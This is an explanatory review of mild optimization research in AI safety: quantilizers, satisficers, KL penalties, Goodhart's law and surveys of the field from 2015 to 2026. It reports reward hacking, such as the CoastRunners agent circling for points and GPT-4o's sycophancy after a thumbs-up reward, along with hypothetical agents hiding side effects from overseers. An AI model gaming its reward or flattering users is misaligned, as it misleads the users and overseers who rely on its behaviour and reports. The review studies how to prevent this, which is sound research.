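# Mild Optimization in AI Safety: Research Status and Strategic Prospects

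## What mild optimization is

Mild optimization is the practice of deliberately limiting how hard an AI system pursues its objective. Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they give the system a measurable substitute, which tends to go wrong when a capable system pursues it too hard. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), lists thirteen alternative names for the idea in its entry *Mild optimization*, from "soft optimization" to "optimehzation". Jessica Taylor worked out the best-known formal version, the quantilizer, in 2015, and loosely related methods later became ordinary parts of training and running language models.

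### A score that stops tracking the goal

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a small, clear case of the underlying problem in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and shifts toward those that earn more reward, to train an agent on the video game CoastRunners. Most people think the goal of the game is to finish a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, but the researchers had assumed that the points would reflect the racing well enough. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

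Finishing the race is the *true objective*, meaning what the designers want. Somebody could have written that objective down for a boat race, but nobody can do so in full for most tasks worth giving to an AI system. The points are the *proxy*, the measurable score that the system optimizes in place of the true objective. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly a procedure selects for the proxy, however that is measured. *Overoptimization* means optimizing the proxy so far that results on the true objective stop improving or get worse.

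Overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022). The law is much older than modern AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates it with schools that teach to the test and nail makers who made huge, useless nails once their quota was set by weight.

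A proxy that fails under pressure has usually worked well before that, which is why people adopt it. In the experiments of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers trained a model to predict which summaries people would prefer and then optimized a second model against those predictions. The summaries first got better. With more optimization they got worse, and eventually the predicted preferences ran opposite to the real ones. (The curve comes from an early version of the predictor, so its exact turning point means little.)

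Optimizing a proxy harder does not always become harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews mathematical results in which the outcome depends on how the proxy's error behaves at the extremes. If very large values of the true objective are more common than very large errors, further optimization stays useful. As the error's tail grows heavier by comparison, further optimization becomes first useless and then harmful. The dangerous kind of error is *heavy-tailed error*, whose extreme values are rarer than ordinary ones but not exponentially rarer.

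A deployed product had a failure of this kind in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and users found it flattering and far too ready to agree. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. Its diagnosis was preliminary and involved several changes, so the clicks were probably only part of the cause. The company's pre-launch tests, which were also proxies, had looked good.

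### Three ways to choose

The abstract of Taylor's paper, reproduced in *New paper* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a hypothetical agent that is tasked with making money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. The table below gives invented numbers for such an agent. The proxy is profit, and the base probability is how often a careful human trader would take each action. These probabilities make up the *base distribution*, the trusted distribution over actions that a method departs from.

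| Action | Base probability | Proxy score | True value | Maximizer | Satisficer (threshold 5) | Quantilizer (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold cash | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | never | rejects | never |
| Buy an index fund | 0.35 | 4 | 4 | never | rejects | never |
| Research and pick shares | 0.15 | 7 | 7 | never | accepts | never |
| Trade on a brief price gap | 0.099999 | 10 | 10 | never | accepts | 99,999 in 100,000 |
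| Cause a crash and profit from it | 0.000001 | 1,000 | −100,000 | always | accepts | 1 in 100,000 |

A *maximizer* picks the option with the highest expected proxy score. It always causes the crash, and would even if the crash scored only 10.01.

A *satisficer* accepts any option whose score passes a set threshold. With the threshold at 5, it may pick shares, trade on the price gap or cause the crash, and the rule favours none of them. Arbital gives the example of an agent whose goal is worth 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. If the agent maximizes the expected value of that goal, it still has reason to go to extremes, because a 0.9999 chance of success beats a 0.999 chance and it can always use more resources to raise the chance further. If it is told to accept any plan with a 0.95 chance of success, it no longer has to go to extremes, but extreme plans remain acceptable. One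 acceptable plan may be to build a maximizer to do the job. Some later designs replace the threshold with an *aspiration*, a target range that the agent should meet and not exceed.

A *quantilizer* ranks actions by proxy score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together have a base probability of q, and samples from them in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.1 in the table, the crash and the price-gap trade together make up exactly the top tenth. The price-gap trade has nearly all of that probability, so the quantilizer nearly always chooses it. This is the best action a careful human trader would take with any regularity.

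At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over the actions the base distribution allows. Delegating to a maximizer is also less of a problem for a quantilizer than for a satisficer because, as MIRI points out, a quantilizer will tend to avoid that action if it is very unlikely under the base distribution.

### The guarantee and what it rests on

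The quantilizer keeps a slice of the base distribution with total probability q and stretches it until its probabilities add up to 1. Stretching divides each probability by q. The action at the edge of the slice may get in only partly, which lowers its share. So if D(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, then for every action

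Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

The *density ratio* Q(a)/D(a), which is how many times likelier an action has become, never exceeds 1/q. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, whatever it may be, so long as it is never negative. Multiply both sides by c(a), add up over all actions, and the result is Taylor's cost bound:

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution.

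The bound appeals because it can be used without knowing c, so it covers even harms that the designers never thought of. With q = 0.01, an action that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution is chosen with a probability of at most one in ten thousand.

A quantilizer also gets the highest expected proxy score of any method that keeps expected harm within 1/q times the base harm for every possible pattern of harm. Because all the harm could come from a single action, this limit means that no action can be more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The best score under that cap comes from raising the highest-scoring actions to the cap until the probability is used up and giving the other actions none, which is what a quantilizer does.

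The table shows the harm of making q too small. The human trader's expected true value is about 3.35. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 does much better, at about 9.0, even with its one-in-100,000 chance of a crash. Lowering q to 0.01 raises the expected proxy score from 10.01 to 10.10 but reduces the expected true value to roughly zero, because the crash becomes ten times likelier while the ordinary trades hardly improve. A designer who could see only the proxy scores would think the smaller q was better.

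The guarantee assumes that the base distribution is safe, because it only limits the quantilizer's expected harm to 1/q times the base distribution's. If human traders caused a crash once in a hundred decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause one every time without exceeding this limit. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, turns the assumption into a condition on human demonstrations. The loss that the proxy misses, averaged over what the demonstrators do, must be at most some number k. The quantilizer's own missed loss is then at most k/q. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but ought not to leave out mistakes that the teacher often makes. That seems fair for driving a car or summarizing an article, but it is harder to judge for a task that no human has done.

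MIRI reports two further weak points from Taylor's analysis. The first is that ordinary actions may have very good or very bad consequences that cancel out on average, and a quantilizer can keep most of the bad ones while losing the good. The second is that the limits multiply when an agent makes repeated choices. An agent that makes two separate choices with q = 1/8 can make a particular harmful pair of actions 64 times likelier, while an agent that quantilized over the pair as a single decision could make it only 8 times likelier. With ten separate choices at q = 0.1, the factor can reach ten billion.

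### The relatives in language-model training

Language-model developers mostly limit optimization with a different measure, *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence). It is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the density ratio, where a policy is the rule that gives each possible output its probability. A divergence of zero means the new policy is identical to the old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The quantilizer in the table makes each action it keeps exactly ten times as likely, so its divergence from the human trader is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

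*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) begins with people comparing a model's outputs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labelers saw four candidate responses at a time and chose the best. The researchers fitted a reward model, a network that predicts such choices, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score on it. The reward model is a proxy, so they added a *KL penalty*, a term that subtracts reward in proportion to the KL divergence from the base distribution. The base distribution in this setting is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, also called the reference policy. For a response y to a prompt x, the system maximizes on average

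r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)],

where r is the reward model's score, π the policy in training, ρ the reference policy, and β the strength of the penalty. The researchers either fixed β or adjusted it during training to hold the divergence near a chosen value.

Like quantilization, the penalty ties a system to a trusted starting point. A quantilizer caps the density ratio of every action, whereas the penalty applies to KL divergence, an average that can stay small even when one action becomes far more likely. In the human trader example, raising the chance of the crash from one in a million to one in a hundred, and shrinking the other probabilities to make room, makes the crash 10,000 times more likely. Yet the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, far below the quantilizer's 2.3. Gao and colleagues make the same point about language models: a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour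 substantially while keeping KL divergence low.

*Best-of-n sampling* draws n outputs from a model, scores them with the proxy and keeps the highest-scoring one. It requires no further training, and a larger n applies more optimization pressure. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post on the forum LessWrong, called it simpler than a quantilizer and almost as good. The two are similar because the best of a hundred draws will usually come from somewhere near the top 1% of the base distribution.

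### Mild optimization and low impact

Mild optimization differs from *low impact*, which limits an agent's side effects, though people often confuse the two. Arbital illustrates the difference with an agent asked to paint one car pink. A mildly optimizing agent paints the car and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score. A low-impact agent paints the car while disturbing as little else as possible, and it may work extremely hard to keep those disturbances small.

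That effort can make low impact fail by itself, because a measure of impact is one more proxy. *Low impact* describes several ways such a measure could fail. If impact means the number of things an action affects, then in a sufficiently detailed model of physics every action affects everything, so all actions get the same maximal penalty and the penalty stops influencing the choice. Other measures might reach their minimum in an absurd outcome, such as all matter being frozen in place. An agent that optimizes mildly puts less strain on such flaws. But mildness alone doesn't rule out large impacts, since a plan that takes little effort to find could still fill galaxies with pink cars. Arbital's entry therefore treats the two as complements and proposes also giving the agent a small, clearly achievable task.

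### Kinds of evidence

Claims about mild optimization rest on different kinds of evidence. Research agendas and surveys of the field show who took up the idea and when, but not whether it works. A proof applies wherever its assumptions are met, so any dispute is about whether those assumptions hold. Controlled experiments can track how a true score rises and falls, but often only because the researchers replaced human wishes with something computable. Gao and colleagues, for example, used a large reward model in place of humans. A published training recipe with a KL penalty shows that the developer used one, but usually not whether safety was the reason. Design proposals for unbuilt systems can show that an idea is coherent. No one has yet directly tested whether mildness would hold in systems more capable than the people supervising them, so conclusions about that depend heavily on expert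 judgement.

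## How it appears in research agendas and field surveys, 2015 to 2026

Mild optimization entered the AI safety literature through a workshop paper on quantilizers by Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI. MIRI announced the work in 2015, ahead of a workshop on AI, ethics and society at the AAAI-16 conference. The announcement describes quantilization as an "error-tolerant" framework. In 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI had distinguished *value specification*, which means writing a better objective, from *error tolerance*, which means assuming the objective will contain mistakes and designing the system to limit the damage they do.

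MIRI called quantilization a formal version of satisficing. This description is loose, because a quantilizer also favours ordinary plans, but surveys of the field still described mild optimization as satisficing ten years later. Taylor also sketched a variant, "targeted-impact" quantilization, which requires the quantilizer to have low impact only in a restricted domain that the designers choose.

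### One topic of eight

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues made mild optimization one of eight research topics in a new MIRI agenda. The others included getting machines to imitate humans reliably, helping overseers judge an AI system's work, limiting side effects, and removing a system's default incentives to deceive its operators or compete for resources.

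Their opening example is a team that asks an advanced system to plan a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team might approve a plan to rent computers and search broadly through possible remedies, but reject a plan to keep adding robotic laboratories until they harm the biosphere. Both plans serve the goal, but the second optimizes for it much harder.

The section on mild optimization adds cases where an obvious fix fails to reduce the system's effort. A system told to make only 1,000 paperclips uses all its resources to make sure the count is right, and a system penalized for side effects works just as hard to keep bystanders from noticing it. These cases are a good reason to treat effort as a separate problem.

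Taylor and colleagues thought that many AI systems of the time were mild only because they lacked resources and capabilities. They expected this protection to disappear as systems improved, so they asked for methods that would still work on systems far more capable than any in existence. They considered a method inadequate in the long term if it relied on the system never thinking of a particular strategy. They had in mind guarantees as strong as "zero significant mistakes" after some initial period.

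Quantilizers don't meet that standard, because Taylor's bound limits only expected harm. The agenda's section on mild optimization doesn't address this mismatch. Taylor and colleagues say the main problem is the practical one of finding a measure over actions from which a random draw is safe, while a random draw from its top 1% is likely to solve the task. They still thought quantilizers pointed in a promising direction, and they called mild optimization a "wide-open field of study".

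Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the same year, an agenda focused on practical problems in the machine learning of the day. Taylor and colleagues cite it at length on side effects and on recognizing unfamiliar situations, but not in their section on mild optimization, which builds mostly on older machine learning work, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Taylor's own paper. So in 2016 the topic rested largely on one researcher's formal work.

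### A long gap and a small revival

LessWrong keeps a list of posts under the same heading as Arbital's entry, which gives a rough picture of what happened next. As the list stood in April 2024, it held twenty posts:

| Period | Posts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2 | Stuart Armstrong on why satisficers want to become maximizers |
| 2015 | 1 | Taylor on quantilizers |
| 2017 to February 2019 | 5 | Vanessa Kosoy on quantilization in finite Markov decision processes, a standard model of repeated choice; Abram Demski on recursive quantilization |
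| March 2019 to May 2022 | 0 | |
| June 2022 | 2 | Megan Kinniment on mild behaviour in agents that are part of their environment |
| 2023 | 10 | Jeremy Gillen on soft optimization; the AI Safety Camp projects |

Taylor has no post on the list after 2015, and Taylor's three co-authors on the 2016 agenda have none. Most of the people who wrote about the topic up to early 2019 had not helped put it on MIRI's agenda.

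In late 2018, a few months before the gap in the list begins, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default. A lack of public posts from MIRI after that date therefore doesn't prove that it did no work. By the end of 2024, MIRI had turned to policy, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) stated that "MIRI is a policy org now." That change came too late to have started the gap. Secrecy, departures and a loss of interest could each have contributed, but the list doesn't show which of them did.

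The count of ten posts for 2023 also somewhat overstates interest in mild optimization. Posting about AI on LessWrong rose sharply that year, volunteers decide which posts get the tag, and several of the ten touch on the topic only in passing. Still, some of the posts reflect a real revival of interest among a handful of people.

Gillen started this work on 2 January 2023 with a post arguing that soft optimization "makes the value target bigger", meaning that designers have more room for error in specifying a system's goals if the system pursues them less hard. He then joined a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings volunteers together for short research projects. The team published its report, *Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart*, on 27 June, with Simon Fischer as first author.

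The second project came from the mathematician Jobst Heitzig. He and Clément Dumas published a post on aspiration-based Q-learning in October 2023, and on 11 November he advertised SatisfIA, another AI Safety Camp project, with the slogan "AI that satisfies without overdoing it". Its agents pursue aspirations and don't maximize anything. Fischer links the two projects, since the 2024 survey names him and Heitzig together. By 2025, the field's surveys listed Gillen under corrigibility, the study of AI systems that accept correction. In a group this small, one person's change of interest can remove a large part of a research area.

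### From agents to language models

In their 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues tried to put alignment problems in machine-learning terms, as its title suggests. They looked for existing engineering practices that resembled mild optimization and found some. In early stopping, an engineer ends training before the model fits its data as closely as it could, because a closer fit would make it worse on new data. Game developers limit how many moves ahead a chess program searches, because the real goal of challenging the player, but not too much, is hard to write down.

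The existing technique closest to mild optimization was *regularization*, in which engineers add a penalty to the training objective to discourage extreme solutions. But penalizing excessive optimization requires a way to measure optimization, and Taylor and colleagues did not know how to do that. They mentioned two measures that come close, one that scores an agent's general intelligence and another, called empowerment, that measures how much an agent can influence its surroundings. To their knowledge, nobody had yet used such a measure to limit a system.

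Within three years, language-model researchers had a workable substitute. The KL penalty in OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* needs no general measure of optimization, because it measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. The researchers followed Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used KL control from 2017 to tune models that generate sequences such as melodies. Jaques and colleagues wanted to raise a reward without losing what the model had learned from real data. The OpenAI researchers did not credit the penalty to MIRI or to quantilizers.

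Judging by the citations, then, the device developed independently of the work on quantilizers, though the researchers had some contact. Paul Christiano co-wrote the 2019 OpenAI paper, and Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that conversations with him had inspired some of their topics. They don't say which topics, so this doesn't show that one line of work led to the other.

Lawrence Chan, a researcher who has worked on evaluating AI systems, wrote on LessWrong in 2023 that someone building a quantilizer now would begin by training a policy they think is safe, such as a language model or an imitator of humans. This policy supplies the base distribution, and a reward model supplies the proxy score. The builder draws many outputs from the policy, scores them, and finds the score at the chosen percentile. The system then uses *rejection sampling*, drawing outputs until one scores at least that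 high.

Rejection sampling that keeps only outputs scoring above a set mark produces exactly a quantilizer. If a fraction q of the policy's outputs score above the mark, rejection sampling gives every output below it a probability of zero and multiplies the probability of every output above it by 1/q, which is Taylor's rule. The system needs 1/q draws on average for each output it keeps, so q = 0.01 means about a hundred draws. Setting the mark too high weakens the guarantee. If the builder aims for the top 1% but only 0.5% of outputs pass, an output can become up to 200 times likelier, rather than 100.

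Chan's recipe deals with half of the problem that Taylor and colleagues had identified. A language model gives the builder a distribution that is easy to sample from and often contains good solutions, which nobody had for open-ended tasks in 2016. The recipe still assumes that a draw from this distribution is safe, since Chan asks only for a policy "that you think is safe". Another participant in the discussion pointed out that language models learn from a great deal of fiction, which may distort their predictions of what a person would do. A third thought such a quantilizer would be easy to build but expected it to perform too poorly for practical use.

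One comment in the same discussion argued that the important part of Taylor's paper was now her proof that quantilizers are optimal when designers know nothing about the pattern of harm, because keeping a new policy close to a safe one, as the KL penalty does, was already a normal part of RLHF. Best-of-n sampling and ideal KL-penalized training are also optimal, but by other criteria. This seems right, and it explains how developers could adopt something close to mild optimization without the quantilizer's guarantee, because the guarantee depends on which limit they use to keep the new policy close to the safe one.

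### What the surveys counted

The eight topics of 2016 fared very differently. Helping overseers judge AI systems has a close successor in scalable oversight. In the 2023 *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the first of three annual surveys, Gavin wrote that the large AI companies seemed to be "betting the farm" on scalable oversight. He estimated that mild optimization had "2?" full-time equivalents working on it.

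| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People named | none | Heitzig, Fischer, Taylor | none |
| Estimated full-time staff | "2?" | "?" | 10–50 |
| Funder | "?" | "?" | Google DeepMind |
| Outputs | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Staff on training-based alignment, for contrast | about 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 500 |

The two outputs for 2023 are Gillen's post and the AI Safety Camp report. The three for 2024 are *How to safely use an optimizer*, a sequence of posts on aspiration-based designs, and a paper on non-maximizing policies that meet several aspirations in expectation. The last two are part of Heitzig's research. Taylor is probably listed for her founding paper, since none of the listed outputs is recognizably hers.

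Two people is very few compared with the thousand or so working on what Gavin calls prosaic alignment, meaning RLHF and similar training, but it was normal for a theoretical agenda. He gives the same figure for Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda and, with a question mark, for John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. He also remarks that the field's active agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered it, though mild optimization had kept its name for seven years.

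All three surveys give the same theory of change, nearly word for word. It predicts that if designers fail to specify a superintelligent system's preferences exactly, everyone will die because of Goodhart's law. If the system satisfices instead of maximizing, according to the theory, humanity keeps some share of the reachable universe instead of none. The more ambitious hope is that mild optimization might turn out to be the recipe for a fully aligned AI. Limiting the damage would justify the research even if that hope proved wrong.

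The surveys' word "satisfice" describes the research poorly, because the agenda's founders had already found satisficing inadequate. Taylor and colleagues warned in 2016 that a satisficer may settle on an extreme plan, and Bostrom, who had suggested satisficing, acknowledged the flaw. The surveys' text hardly changed over three years, which suggests that the compilers carried it forward without reworking it.

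The 2024 edition also classifies mild optimization as a response to goals that "misgeneralize out of distribution", where a system learns a goal that fits its training and then pursues the wrong thing in new situations. But the stated theory of change concerns preferences that designers fail to specify, and the survey has a separate category for values that are hard to specify. Someone searching the survey by problem would miss the connection between mild optimization and that category.

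A larger difficulty is that the surveys' counts for mild optimization cover the people who use the name and leave out much of the research on the same problem. In 2023, Gavin put work on overoptimization under a separate entry, "understanding optimisation". *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* puts *Catastrophic Goodhart* under training-based alignment and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* under reward learning, although both papers examine what happens when designers hold a system close to a trusted policy. Conjecture, a company that wanted AI to reason with human-like heuristics so that it would "default to not being extreme", had its own entry and an estimated eleven staff.

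The 2025 figures look like a sharp rise but are the hardest to interpret. Arb Research, Gavin's organization, published that edition and left the theory of change unchanged. Its summary data list 10–50 staff and Google DeepMind as the funder, but give no names. Nothing in the two earlier entries points to DeepMind, so the rise may well come from including a different kind of work. DeepMind's 2025 research on myopic optimization would fit the description. It trains agents to look only one step ahead, to keep them from learning long schemes for gaming a reward.

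The summary data count the four outputs without giving their titles, so they don't show whether SatisfIA's line of work continued. Judging by subject, one of the four may be *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. The post proposes giving AI goals like those of living things, which need temperature, food and company to stay within a range and are harmed by too much of any of them. But it treats active avoidance of excess as "significantly stricter" than mild optimization. A mild optimizer stops pushing once it has enough, whereas a homeostatic agent also tries to reduce any excess. If the survey did include this post, its mild optimization category had become broader than the post's own use of the term.

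The comparison with the more than 500 people working on iterative alignment (the later name for prosaic alignment) needs similar care. Arb Research gives that number only "in some sense", and the estimates are too rough for the fall from about 1,000 to be evidence that people left. The category also includes post-training teams at most of the large AI companies. Some of those people work with KL penalties and other limits on optimization, which is related to mild optimization but not counted under that heading.

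None of the surveys claims much precision. Gavin expected his to contain more than ten false claims. The compilers spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025. They used only public information and described themselves as non-specialists in almost all of the work they covered. The 2025 team searched widely, processing every alignment paper on the main preprint server and every post on the Alignment Forum. It admits that its survey mostly captures problems on which people can already write papers. That favours experiments over early theoretical work, and the survey also misses anything that companies keep private.

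The 2025 edition also contained mistakes. After it was published, someone from AE Studio, a company whose research it covers, reported that three outputs in the company's entry had correct links but titles that matched no real paper or post, and that a critique listed there didn't exist. The commenter suspected that a language model had introduced the errors. In reply to questions about AI use, the team said it had written the review itself and had disclosed where it used language models. The errors are a reason to check titles and counts against the works themselves, though one bad entry doesn't discredit the others.

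There is no comparable count for 2026 yet. The compilers said they were thinking of replacing the annual survey with a continuously updated one. On the old schedule, a fourth edition would not be due until the end of the year.

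## Proofs that favour holding back when the objective is uncertain

The theoretical case for mild optimization consists of a few mathematical arguments, each of which assumes that the designers know something about the proxy's error. The assumed knowledge differs, so the arguments lead to different limits on optimization, and some lead to no fixed limit.

### The optimizer's curse

Estimates can be right on average for every option and still be too high for the option chosen because of them. Suppose two plans are each worth 10, and an evaluator's estimate of each is independently 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal chance. Each estimate averages 10, but the higher of the two averages 11, because at least one is 12 three times in four. With ten such plans, the highest estimate is 12 in all but one case in 1,024. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

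Fischer and colleagues state the general result in the *AISC team report* (2023), the AI Safety Camp report on soft optimization. Let V(a) be the true value of option a, let U(a) be its proxy score, and suppose that U(a) equals V(a) plus an error that averages zero. Let a* be the option with the highest proxy score. Then, for any set of true values,

average of U(a*) ≥ highest V(a) ≥ average of V(a*).

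The left-hand step holds because the average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages. The right-hand step holds because no way of choosing can beat the best option.

The curse alone is no reason to hold back. All the plans in the example are worth 10, so picking the one with the top score leads to disappointment but not to a worse outcome. Picking the top score can lead to a worse outcome when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Plan A scores 3 on a test whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and plan B scores 5 on a test whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. Bayes' rule shrinks each score toward 0, by more when the test is noisier, and gives an expected true value of 2.4 for A and 1.0 for B. An agent that maximizes the raw score picks B, even though A has the higher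 expected value.

The agent that corrects its scores is still a maximizer, since it picks the plan with the highest corrected estimate. Fischer and colleagues show that this is the best possible policy if the agent's beliefs are ideal, meaning that they include everything anybody knows about how the proxy might fail. The corrected estimate is then right on average even for the plan the agent picks, so the curse disappears. Mild optimization would only reduce the value such an agent achieves.

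The team doubted that any real agent could have such beliefs. Exact updating takes too much computation. The best-looking actions also tend to be far from those the designers have data on, so the agent has to rely heavily on its prior assumptions. It may also have no reliable way to correct its beliefs about values after deployment. An agent whose beliefs are only estimates maximizes a proxy for the ideal calculation, so Goodhart's law applies again, one level up. Giving the agent beliefs about the errors in its beliefs only moves the problem up another level. The team hoped that the first layer of correction would help but expected little from further layers.

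Their toy examples show that the effect of optimizing harder depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. In one, the typical size of the error varied from action to action. The expected true value peaked at moderate proxy scores and then fell back toward the prior average, because a very high score mostly indicated an action with a very large error. In another, which the team called "Goodhart's rollercoaster", the errors clustered around three different values. The expected true value rose and fell more than once as the score increased, so a limit on optimization pressure could leave an agent in one of the dips. The team had not yet tested whether soft optimizers do better than an imperfect Bayesian, so its report gives a reason to hold back but does not prove that doing so helps.

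### A budget for unknown harm

Taylor's argument for quantilizers needs no prior over true values, because it guards against the worst case. She gave a second version in January 2016, according to LessWrong's *Quantilization* page. A designer has a proxy and knows only that it is off by at most k on average over the base distribution. The designer wants the policy with the highest true value if the errors lie in the worst possible places.

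It helps to imagine an adversary who places the errors after seeing the policy. The adversary gains nothing by making an action better than it looks, so all of the error goes into hidden harm. An action with base probability D(a) can hide harm of up to k/D(a). If the policy picks that action with probability Q(a), the expected loss is k × Q(a)/D(a). The adversary therefore chooses the action with the largest density ratio, and

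guaranteed true value = average proxy score − k × largest density ratio.

A quantilizer gets the highest proxy score under any cap on the density ratio. The best policy is therefore a quantilizer for some value of q, unless even that quantilizer's guarantee is worse than doing nothing.

The formula also determines q. The best slice starts with the highest-scoring action and widens for as long as the next action's proxy score exceeds the value guaranteed so far. In the stock-trading example, the one-in-a-million crash has a hidden harm of 101,000 (its proxy score minus its true value), so k is 0.101. The table gives the best slice for that k and for three larger values.

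| Average hidden harm (k) | Best q | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.101 | 0.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 | do nothing | 0 |

A designer who knew only the first figure would arrive at q = 0.1 even without knowing that markets can crash. The less the designer trusts the proxy, the closer the agent stays to the human trader, and if that trust is low enough, the agent should refuse to act.

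Someone still has to supply k, and Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) proposes getting a limit of this kind from learning theory. A *generalization bound* is an upper limit on a trained model's average error on new cases of the kind it trained on. Designers can estimate one by testing the model on held-out examples. Gillen replaces the single proxy score with a learned probability distribution over each policy's true value. He then assumes a bound on how badly that distribution fits the truth, averaged over ordinary human policies. Making any policy up to 1/q times more likely can loosen the bound by the same factor. The agent chooses the mix of policies that does best in the worst case the loosened bound allows.

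The answer is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also excludes the highest-scoring policies because their estimates are too noisy, which a quantilizer never does. As the designers' information improves, the agent may optimize harder, and in Gillen's toy examples q ranged from 0.63 down to 0.02. Gillen thought the main novelty was a limit that designers can determine "without just guessing a number", though Taylor had already proved a similar result for a simpler bound.

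Such bounds can be very loose. Gillen cites one that puts the error of an image classifier for handwritten digits below about 16 percent, when its estimated true error is 1.8 percent. The bounds also give little information about situations that never occur under the base distribution, and Gillen expected the resulting caution to limit an agent's abilities enough to tempt people to bypass it. He has since noted that most of what he wrote before mid-2023 does not represent his current views on how difficult alignment is, so the post may not reflect his present opinion, but this doesn't affect the mathematics.

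The problem of repeated choices disappears if harms add up, because an agent can then quantilize each decision separately and keep total expected harm within 1/q times the base level. Taylor described a case where they don't, in which an AI buys or sells one share every minute and the base distribution gives each choice a probability of one half. Without anyone knowing, another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and, after a million choices, runs the file as a program. The sequence of trades could encode a dangerous AI even though no single trade is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution.

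### Two readings of the KL penalty

The KL penalty in language-model training has an optimality argument of its own, which begins with a formula for the policy that the penalty favours. Without the prompt, the training objective is the average under π of r(y) − β log [π(y) / ρ(y)], where ρ is the reference policy. Define a new policy

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log [π*(y)/ρ(y)] + β log Z. When this replaces r(y) in the objective, ρ cancels and leaves

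β log Z − β × KL divergence of π from π*.

The term β log Z does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So the best policy is π*, which multiplies each output's base probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a model can give a plain answer, with base probability 0.9 and reward 0, or a flashy answer, with base probability 0.1 and reward 2. With β = 1, the flashy answer's weight grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. After rescaling, the model gives the plain answer 55 percent of the time and the flashy one 45 percent, whereas a maximizer would always give the flashy one.

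*Your Policy Regularizer Is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans et al., 2022) shows that this mixture hedges against an adversary that sees the policy and then subtracts an amount Δ(y) from each output's reward. The average of exp(Δ(y)/β) over the base distribution may not exceed 1. Under the worst subtraction this limit allows, the policy's average reward equals the KL-penalized objective. That subtraction is Δ(y) = β log [π(y)/ρ(y)], which is largest for the outputs whose probability training has raised by the largest factor.

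In the example, the adversary takes 1.51 from the flashy answer and, to stay within budget, must add 0.49 to the plain one. Both answers are then worth 0.49, so neither is the better choice. The base distribution would guarantee only 0.20, and always giving the flashy answer would guarantee only −0.30.

The KL hedge covers a much narrower range of errors than Taylor's does. Under her premise, an action's hidden harm can be as large as k/D(a), which grows in proportion to the action's rarity. Under the KL budget, the limit is β log (1/ρ(y)), which grows only with the logarithm of rarity and is about 13.8 times β for a one-in-a-million action. To cover the hidden harm of the market crash, β would have to be about 7,300. Ordinary trades differ by at most 10 points, so a penalty that strong would leave the trader's behaviour almost unchanged. Most ways of restraining a policy are optimal against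 some adversary, so calling one "robust" means little unless its designers specify which errors they expect.

*RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference* (Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley, 2022) interprets the same formula as a Bayesian update. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence, then rescales the result to give the updated probability. Here the base distribution is the prior, and exp(reward/β) takes the place of the likelihood. The prior describes which outputs are plausible, and the update adds the information that the output should be a good one. A smaller β makes the reward count as stronger evidence. A quantilizer also performs this kind of update, with a likelihood of 1 for every action above the cut-off and 0 for every action below it.

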